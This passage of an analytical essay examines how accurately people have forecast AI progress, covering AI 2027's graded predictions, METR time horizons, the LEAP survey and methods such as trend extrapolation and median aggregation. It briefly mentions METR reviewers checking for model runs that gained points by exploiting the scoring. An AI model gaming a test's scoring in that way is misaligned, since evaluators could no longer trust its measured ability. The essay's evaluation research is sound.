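If *A* rises 2.8-fold, as commits did, and *H* stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited *A* would raise output by no more than 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the model shows how a forecaster could be right about AI's coding ability and still expect far too many new products.

*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a study that used a classifier to detect AI-written functions in over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. The study estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States and has raised the number of code contributions by 3.6%. This increase is much smaller than the one Demirer and colleagues found, perhaps because they measured the effect on developers who had adopted the tools.

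CircleCI, a company whose software tests code automatically, analysed 28 million test runs. According to the publisher O'Reilly, total activity increased by 59%, but the median team's activity on the main version of the code fell by 7%. These figures aren't quite comparable, because a few very busy teams can raise the total without affecting the median.

The obstacles may be temporary. The economist Daron Acemoglu has argued in Fortune that any new technology requires changes in organisation, further investment and better skills before it makes firms more productive. App usage is also a hard test to pass, because people have limited time to spend on apps, however many good ones appear.

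### How *AI 2027* has fared

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. It also predicted that a leading company would be worth $500 billion by June, but OpenAI didn't reach that valuation until October. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and has since moved further ahead of the prediction.

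The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Weighting the 15 predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the group considers less informative. The result for time horizons depends on the version of the forecast. Measured horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's model, but 0.66 times the pace of the path on its published graph, which contained an error.

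*AI 2027*'s estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research also scored badly, but this has little to do with the pace of progress. AI Futures Project explains that its estimate for early 2025 was too high because it wrote the scenario before METR's first trial appeared. By late 2025, according to the group, AI was providing roughly the speedup they had estimated for early 2025.

A scenario isn't necessarily its writers' best guess, either. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, has given a median date for AGI of around 2031, so by his own estimate AI would probably progress more slowly than the scenario describes. The group's forecasts moved later during 2025, but in November 2026 AI Futures Project published an update entitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The new forecast may be no more accurate than the old one, but if it is more accurate, those who lengthened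 their timelines because of the 65% figure overreacted to one slow year.

### Impressive or useful

To reconcile the two records, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests that AI models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. Forecasters would then underestimate test scores and overestimate practical effects.

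Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception. This exception is serious because revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, a larger miss than on any of the survey's benchmarks. Customers are unlikely to have paid so much more for tools that had only become better at passing tests.

The forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, who finished third of the 421 participants, fit the proposal even less well. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue, which reached about $30.5 billion rather than the $17 billion she expected. The outdated starting figure accounts for part of that error. She then predicted a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index for the end of 2026. The best model had already beaten that by November, so within two years she had gone from overestimating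 benchmark progress to underestimating it.

Defenders of Patel's proposal can reply that revenue measures what customers think AI is worth. The developers in METR's first trial would presumably have paid for a tool that slowed them down. In METR's 2026 survey, the median worker would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, although METR considers these answers weak evidence. Businesses can't stay mistaken about the benefits forever, but they could for a year or two while revenue grows.

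Revenue can also grow quickly while its effect on the economy is still small. The yearly revenue in the AI Digest survey equaled only about a thousandth of American GDP.

Practical effects can also lag behind test scores without lagging behind forecasts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The average economist gave a 61% chance of at least "moderate" progress by 2030, which would include AI that can do nearly all freelance programming jobs of up to five days. Yet the median forecast in every group was economic growth of 2.5% a year, only half a percentage point above the usual medium-term forecast. The economists' reasons included slow adoption and bottlenecks. Growth of 2.5% would therefore match these forecasts, even if it seemed small compared with AI's abilities.

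Usefulness therefore covers several things that can change at different rates. Revenue grew faster than forecast, and so did AI's contribution to research at Anthropic, if METR's estimate is right. Developers saved less time than experts expected, and the extra apps they produced haven't increased total usage. Applying the same correction to forecasts of all practical effects will make some of them worse.

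### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to be cautious

Some forecasts may be wrong because people don't say what they believe. AI companies need investors, and researchers need grants, so both benefit when others expect rapid progress. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%, using its own definition of powerful AI, though it gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview quoted by the forecasting company FutureSearch that there was "some over-prediction going on in the industry". Neither statement proves that anyone was insincere, because people may have believed in rapid progress before they joined an AI company.

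Other incentives favour cautious forecasts. A researcher who predicts a breakthrough that doesn't come may look like a salesman, whereas few people remember who predicted that a breakthrough would take longer than it did. Reacting against hype can also make researchers more cautious, as Bowman complained. Companies might also want to play down abilities that could attract regulators, though developers did publish the high hacking scores that many participants in the AI Digest survey had expected them to withhold.

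Forecasts from the 1970s hint that incentives affect predictions. The few people who published dates expected AI too early, while most respondents to Michie's survey, who would have gained no attention from a bold answer, expected a long wait. But optimists may have been more eager to publish. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the same researchers' public and anonymous forecasts.

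## Methods for correcting the forecasts, and how well they work

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, so a correction has to match the error in each forecast rather than move them all in one direction. Researchers have tested some methods much more thoroughly than others, and some of the best trials were on subjects unrelated to AI.

| Method | Error it addresses | Main evidence | On AI? |
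|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling times, logarithmic charts | Underestimating compound growth | Students and the public judging epidemics | No |
| Starting from the trend | Ignoring past rates of change | A scored tournament | Yes, among other topics |
| Combining forecasts | Errors peculiar to one person | The same tournament | Yes, among other topics |
| Training in probability judgement | Poor calibration | Volunteers forecasting world events | No |
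| Structured debate | Ignoring what opponents know | Forecasts before and after discussion | Yes, but without a control group |
| Several question formats | Framing effects | Surveys of AI researchers | Yes, but only to detect the effect |
| Fixing tests and elicitation in advance | Changing the test to suit the result | METR's working practice | Yes, but not as a trial |
| Equal conditions for people and machines | Mistaking an obstacle for a missing ability | Repeated tests of AI systems | Yes, but not on forecasts |
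| A scored record of surprises | Selective memory | A few forecasters' own reviews | Yes, as case histories |

### Stating growth in a form people can judge

A researcher can describe the same growth as 230% a year or as a doubling every seven months. Schonger and Sele asked students to estimate the spread of infections, and the students were much more accurate when given doubling times than when given percentages. When infections grew by 9% a day, or doubled about every eight days, the correct figure after 30 days was about 13,000. Students who read the percentage gave a median answer of 5,000, and 65% of them were too low. Students who read the doubling time gave a median answer of 15,000, and 41% were too low.

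Asking about time instead of quantity may also help. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* compares asking people how many cases slower growth would avoid with asking how much time it would gain, and reports the bias in the answers about cases. A survey on AI could likewise ask how many months it will take the best time horizon to reach eight hours, instead of how long the horizon will be in three years.

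The evidence on logarithmic charts conflicts. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, the charts made people's forecasts nearly correct, whatever range the axis covered. *Is my visualization better than yours?* reports a trade-off. People using a linear axis read values with about 90% accuracy, but around 40% of them made mistakes when comparing how two curves would continue. The logarithmic axis helped with that comparison, though people misread its small tick marks as evenly spaced.

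*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* found that, among more than 2,000 participants, those who saw linear axes understood the graphs better and made better predictions than those who saw logarithmic axes. The logarithmic group's predictions were higher and, on average, unreasonable. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* found that the choice of axis made no difference to people's support for confinement, so even a better grasp of growth may not change what people conclude from it.

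AI researchers see logarithmic charts more often than these participants did, and may read them better. They can also avoid the problem by calculating the forecast from the fitted line instead of judging it by eye.

### Trends and medians

A forecaster can start from the trend by taking the latest value, extending the past rate of growth to the date in question, and only then adjusting for particular reasons. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a rule that extended the trend without adjusting it. Many of the questions suited such a rule, but the result is still a reason to expect anyone who departs far from the trend to justify doing so.

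A forecaster who extrapolates from past progress has to choose which period to use and which tasks the forecast covers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster growth on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies have targeted in training. That faster rate may be too high for forecasts of other work.

A simpler method is to have several people forecast separately and take the median. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that this improved accuracy in the tournament by roughly one standard deviation, about the gap between an average participant and one who beats five in six of the others. For comparison, a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

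A median removes the errors that differ between people and keeps the error they share. If everyone's forecast is off by a common amount *b*, plus an independent personal error with standard deviation *σ*, the average of *n* forecasts has an expected squared error of

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*

Combining AI forecasts reduces the errors that vary between forecasters, but not an error they share because of a common bias or outdated figure. Suppose forecasts of a benchmark score are 10 points too low on average, and individual forecasters also have independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. The expected squared error is 500 for one forecaster and 116 for the average of 25. Adding a million more forecasters would reduce it only to about 100. Medians behave in much the same way.

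### One forecast worked through

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) opened the eighth round of its LEAP survey on 20 April 2026. The longest 80% time horizon on METR's chart was then 1.5 hours, and FRI asked what the longest would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

About 8.4 months remained. With a doubling time of seven months or of four, the trend gives

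1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) ≈ 6.4 hours

The experts' median almost exactly matches the slower trend, so they didn't underestimate compounding at that rate, whether or not they did this calculation. If 3.4 hours is too low, the rate or the starting value was wrong.

On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. AI's horizon appeared to double in 18 days because METR publishes its measurements with a delay. The model already existed when the survey opened, so the figure of 1.5 hours was already out of date. The next table shows how much this matters.

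| Best horizon on 20 April | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 3.1 hours | 7.1 hours | 13 hours |

Using the old starting value halves the forecast, a slightly larger effect than choosing the slower trend. Combining the groups couldn't have helped, because all three had the same starting value. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so a few respondents may have seen the new figure before they answered.

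For the experts' median forecast to be right, the best horizon could grow by only another 10% in the rest of the year, which is less than a month's growth even on the slower trend. Naam puts Mythos Preview's horizon at four hours, perhaps from a different version of the data. By that figure, the best horizon had already passed the experts' median.

FRI compares the forecasts only with the May result. For the models of autumn 2026, Naam's figures imply 80% time horizons of about nine hours at OpenAI and six at Google, if scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are converted into time horizons. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index and estimated 30 to 40 hours. These extrapolations all imply that 3.4 hours was too low, but the highest is at least five times the lowest.

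A direct measurement at the end of the year may not settle the matter either. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results from new, longer tasks, and changing the tasks can shift results substantially. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the previous change raised the 50% horizons of GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. A 55% increase would turn a measured horizon of 3.4 hours into one of 5.3 hours without any improvement in the model.

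Even a clear miss would be weak evidence of bias, because a median alone doesn't show how surprised the experts would be by nine hours. The case is better evidence about method, because it shows a plausible calculation going wrong when the first number was out of date.

### Asking twice

FRI also asked when AI would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. One can compare the answers with the forecasts for the end of 2026, because the two questions concern the same curve. If *h*(*t*) is the best horizon achieved by time *t*, and *T* is the date on which it reaches eight hours, then

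P(*T* ≤ *t*) = P(*h*(*t*) ≥ 8 hours)

Therefore, if a person's forecasts are consistent, their median date for reaching eight hours is the date on which their median horizon is eight hours. The last two columns below show how fast horizons would have to double to fit both answers, using the middle of the year each group named as the date.

| Group | Best horizon at end of 2026 | Eight hours reached | Doubling time in 2026 | Doubling time afterwards |
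|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 15 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 34 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 89 months |

All three groups' answers implied that progress would slow sharply as soon as 2027 began. At a steady seven months per doubling, 3.4 hours would become eight by September 2027. The more likely explanation is that people extended the trend when asked about this year and guessed when asked about a distant date. But some panellists may expect such a slowdown, and a group's medians can be inconsistent even when each member's answers are consistent.

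AI Impacts found the same kind of inconsistency among AI researchers by giving different halves of its sample different wordings, but this didn't correct anyone's forecast. Asking each person both questions and showing them what their answers imply would give them a chance to resolve the inconsistency. They might do so by changing the more accurate answer, so the comparison can expose weak reasoning but can't guarantee an accurate forecast.

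### Training and structured disagreement

The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. It randomly assigned some of them to a course of less than an hour on using base rates, averaging estimates and avoiding common biases. Their Brier scores were roughly a tenth better than those of untrained volunteers, equivalent to a drop from 0.25 to about 0.225.

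Calibration training was tested in a forecasting tournament that assigned participants at random, which makes this one of the stronger trials of any corrective method. But the questions were about world politics and economics, and the training can't supply missing facts about AI. Superforecasters, many of whom earned the title in that tournament, still gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

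Debate can supply missing facts if the better-informed side prevails. FRI designed its 2022 tournament partly to test whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. On computing power, the discussion moved the experts away from what now looks like the better forecast, so agreement after a debate doesn't prove that the forecasts have improved.

METR and FRI tried a more modest approach soon after GPT-5's release, in a pilot with eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Participants said how particular test results would change their forecasts, instead of arguing. The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would bring as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts better methods as the extra computing power that the old methods would have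 needed to get the same results.

The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%, which would remove most of the disagreement. If AI beat people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, the medians would change little, because many participants already expected that.

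The participants disagreed much more about the consequences, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every extreme event on the list, and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when participants supposed that progress had tripled in speed. These numbers are only suggestive, because there were just 18 participants and some seem to have understood the terms differently. The method is still useful to researchers who disagree about timelines, because they can use it to identify which experiments would change anyone's view.

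### Fixing the test before the result

A forecaster who waits to see a result before deciding what it means can always avoid being surprised. To prevent this, they can write down beforehand which test and version will count, which tools are allowed, and how high a score would change their mind.

Testers can do the same with elicitation. METR first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks, which it uses to choose the software that runs the model and to fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Reviewers check for runs that gained points by exploiting the scoring, and METR checks whether the model had a large enough budget to finish. Using separate sets gives the model a fair chance while preventing testers from tuning the setup to raise the final score.

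The same plan should also specify the statistical method, because METR's results have become more sensitive to that choice. Fithian compared methods of estimating the horizon by how well each predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. That predictive accuracy is a better reason to choose a method than the estimate it produces.

Fair tests also need equal conditions for people and machines. In an experiment on nested sentences, Lampinen reversed an earlier conclusion by giving language models the examples that people had received. METR generally gives its human testers the same instructions and tools as the AI, but the comparison is fair only for newcomers to a project, since someone who already knew it would be faster.

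A forecast about replacing experienced staff therefore needs a different comparison. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's capabilities index. Both kinds of result can be right, but a forecaster who chooses between them after seeing the results can defend almost any prediction.

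### Keeping score of surprises

People remember their surprises selectively, so a written record is more useful than an impression of having been "too conservative". Forecasters can record the percentile of their predicted distribution at which each result fell. A well-calibrated forecaster's results will average the 50th percentile in the long run. With *n* independent forecasts, chance alone typically moves that average by about 29/√*n* points either way.

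For ten forecasts, the chance error in the average percentile is 9 points, so an average above the 68th percentile would be fair evidence of expecting too little progress. Steinhardt's two results for June 2023, at the 41st and 66th percentiles, average 53.5, with a chance error of about 20, so they don't show whether he expected too little. Several questions on the same topic provide less evidence than the same number on different topics.

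Correcting forecasts based on a short track record can also make them worse. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) revisited arguments for very fast progress that year, which he had found fairly compelling. In that scenario, the 50% time horizon might have reached eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's tasks at the time. Progress had been only somewhat faster than before, and he revised his timelines. His forecast of the speedup in 2026 later looked too low. Anyone who had concluded from 2025 that forecasts of progress should generally be lowered would have made the 2026 error larger.

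### The danger of overcorrecting

Moving every date earlier improves a set of forecasts only if the forecasts were too late. When Levermore did this to the forecasts from the 2016 survey, the Brier score became worse, because the shift made the forecasts about language more accurate but those about robots less accurate.

A trend's growth rate can also change. If horizons double every four months for a year and every seven months in the year after that, they will grow about 26-fold. A forecaster who assumed seven months throughout would have predicted 11-fold growth, and one who had switched to four months would have predicted 64-fold. Both are wrong by a factor of 2.4, so switching to the faster rate did not improve accuracy.

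Progress may slow for two reasons. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. On this view, companies have sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Once that training takes up a sizable part of the computing budget, they can't keep expanding it faster than the budget grows. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the recent acceleration. If so, progress could slow when spending does, even if AI is helping with the research. Neither argument gives a date that forecasters can rely on, and the results up to November 2026 show no slowdown yet.

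Noise is another cause of overcorrection. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra raised her January forecast for the end of 2026 from 24 hours to more than 100 after Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours. But the 95% interval for that score ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A steady path from 5 hours to 24 would have passed through about 7 hours when the model came out, which is inside the interval, so the score by itself was compatible with her January forecast.

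Cotra had other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once, and AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Her new guess may well be closer to the truth, but METR's tasks at the time were too short to confirm a horizon of 100 hours.

After METR's November report on Anthropic, many forecasters moved their dates at once. Mother Jones describes people who had thought the most extreme dangers were perhaps a decade away and now expect them within a few years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks they were right to move in this direction, and that many should have done so months earlier. He also worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance of even fully automated AI research by then at under 50%.

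Most of these revisions respond to the same report, whose key data outsiders can't see, so they don't independently confirm one another. A forecaster counts the same evidence three times by moving a date once for the report, again because a respected colleague has moved theirs, and a third time because the news describes a general shift.

### A procedure for one forecast

Trials have tested parts of this procedure separately, so nobody knows how much the whole procedure would improve a forecast. Applying it to a question like FRI's takes perhaps an hour.

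1. Write down what will count: the benchmark and its version, the permitted tools, the date, and who decides. Include what happens if the organiser changes the tasks.
2. Find the latest result and the release date of the model that achieved it. Then list newer models that nobody has scored. In April 2026, this step would have turned up Claude Mythos Preview.
3. Extend the trend in doublings, using at least two rates that the data could support. Check whether the benchmark has a ceiling below the answer.
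4. Adjust for anything the trend leaves out, with a reason and a size for each adjustment. State a median and the values that have a 10% chance of being too high or too low.
5. Turn the question round and forecast the date of a fixed result. If the two answers imply a sudden change of pace, find a reason for the change or revise one of them.
6. Collect forecasts that other people made separately and take the median. Ask whoever is furthest from it what they know, and which result would change their mind.
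7. When the answer arrives, record its percentile, including for the dull forecasts that came out about right. After ten or more largely unrelated questions, correct for a consistent error, but by less than its average size, since part of any average is luck.
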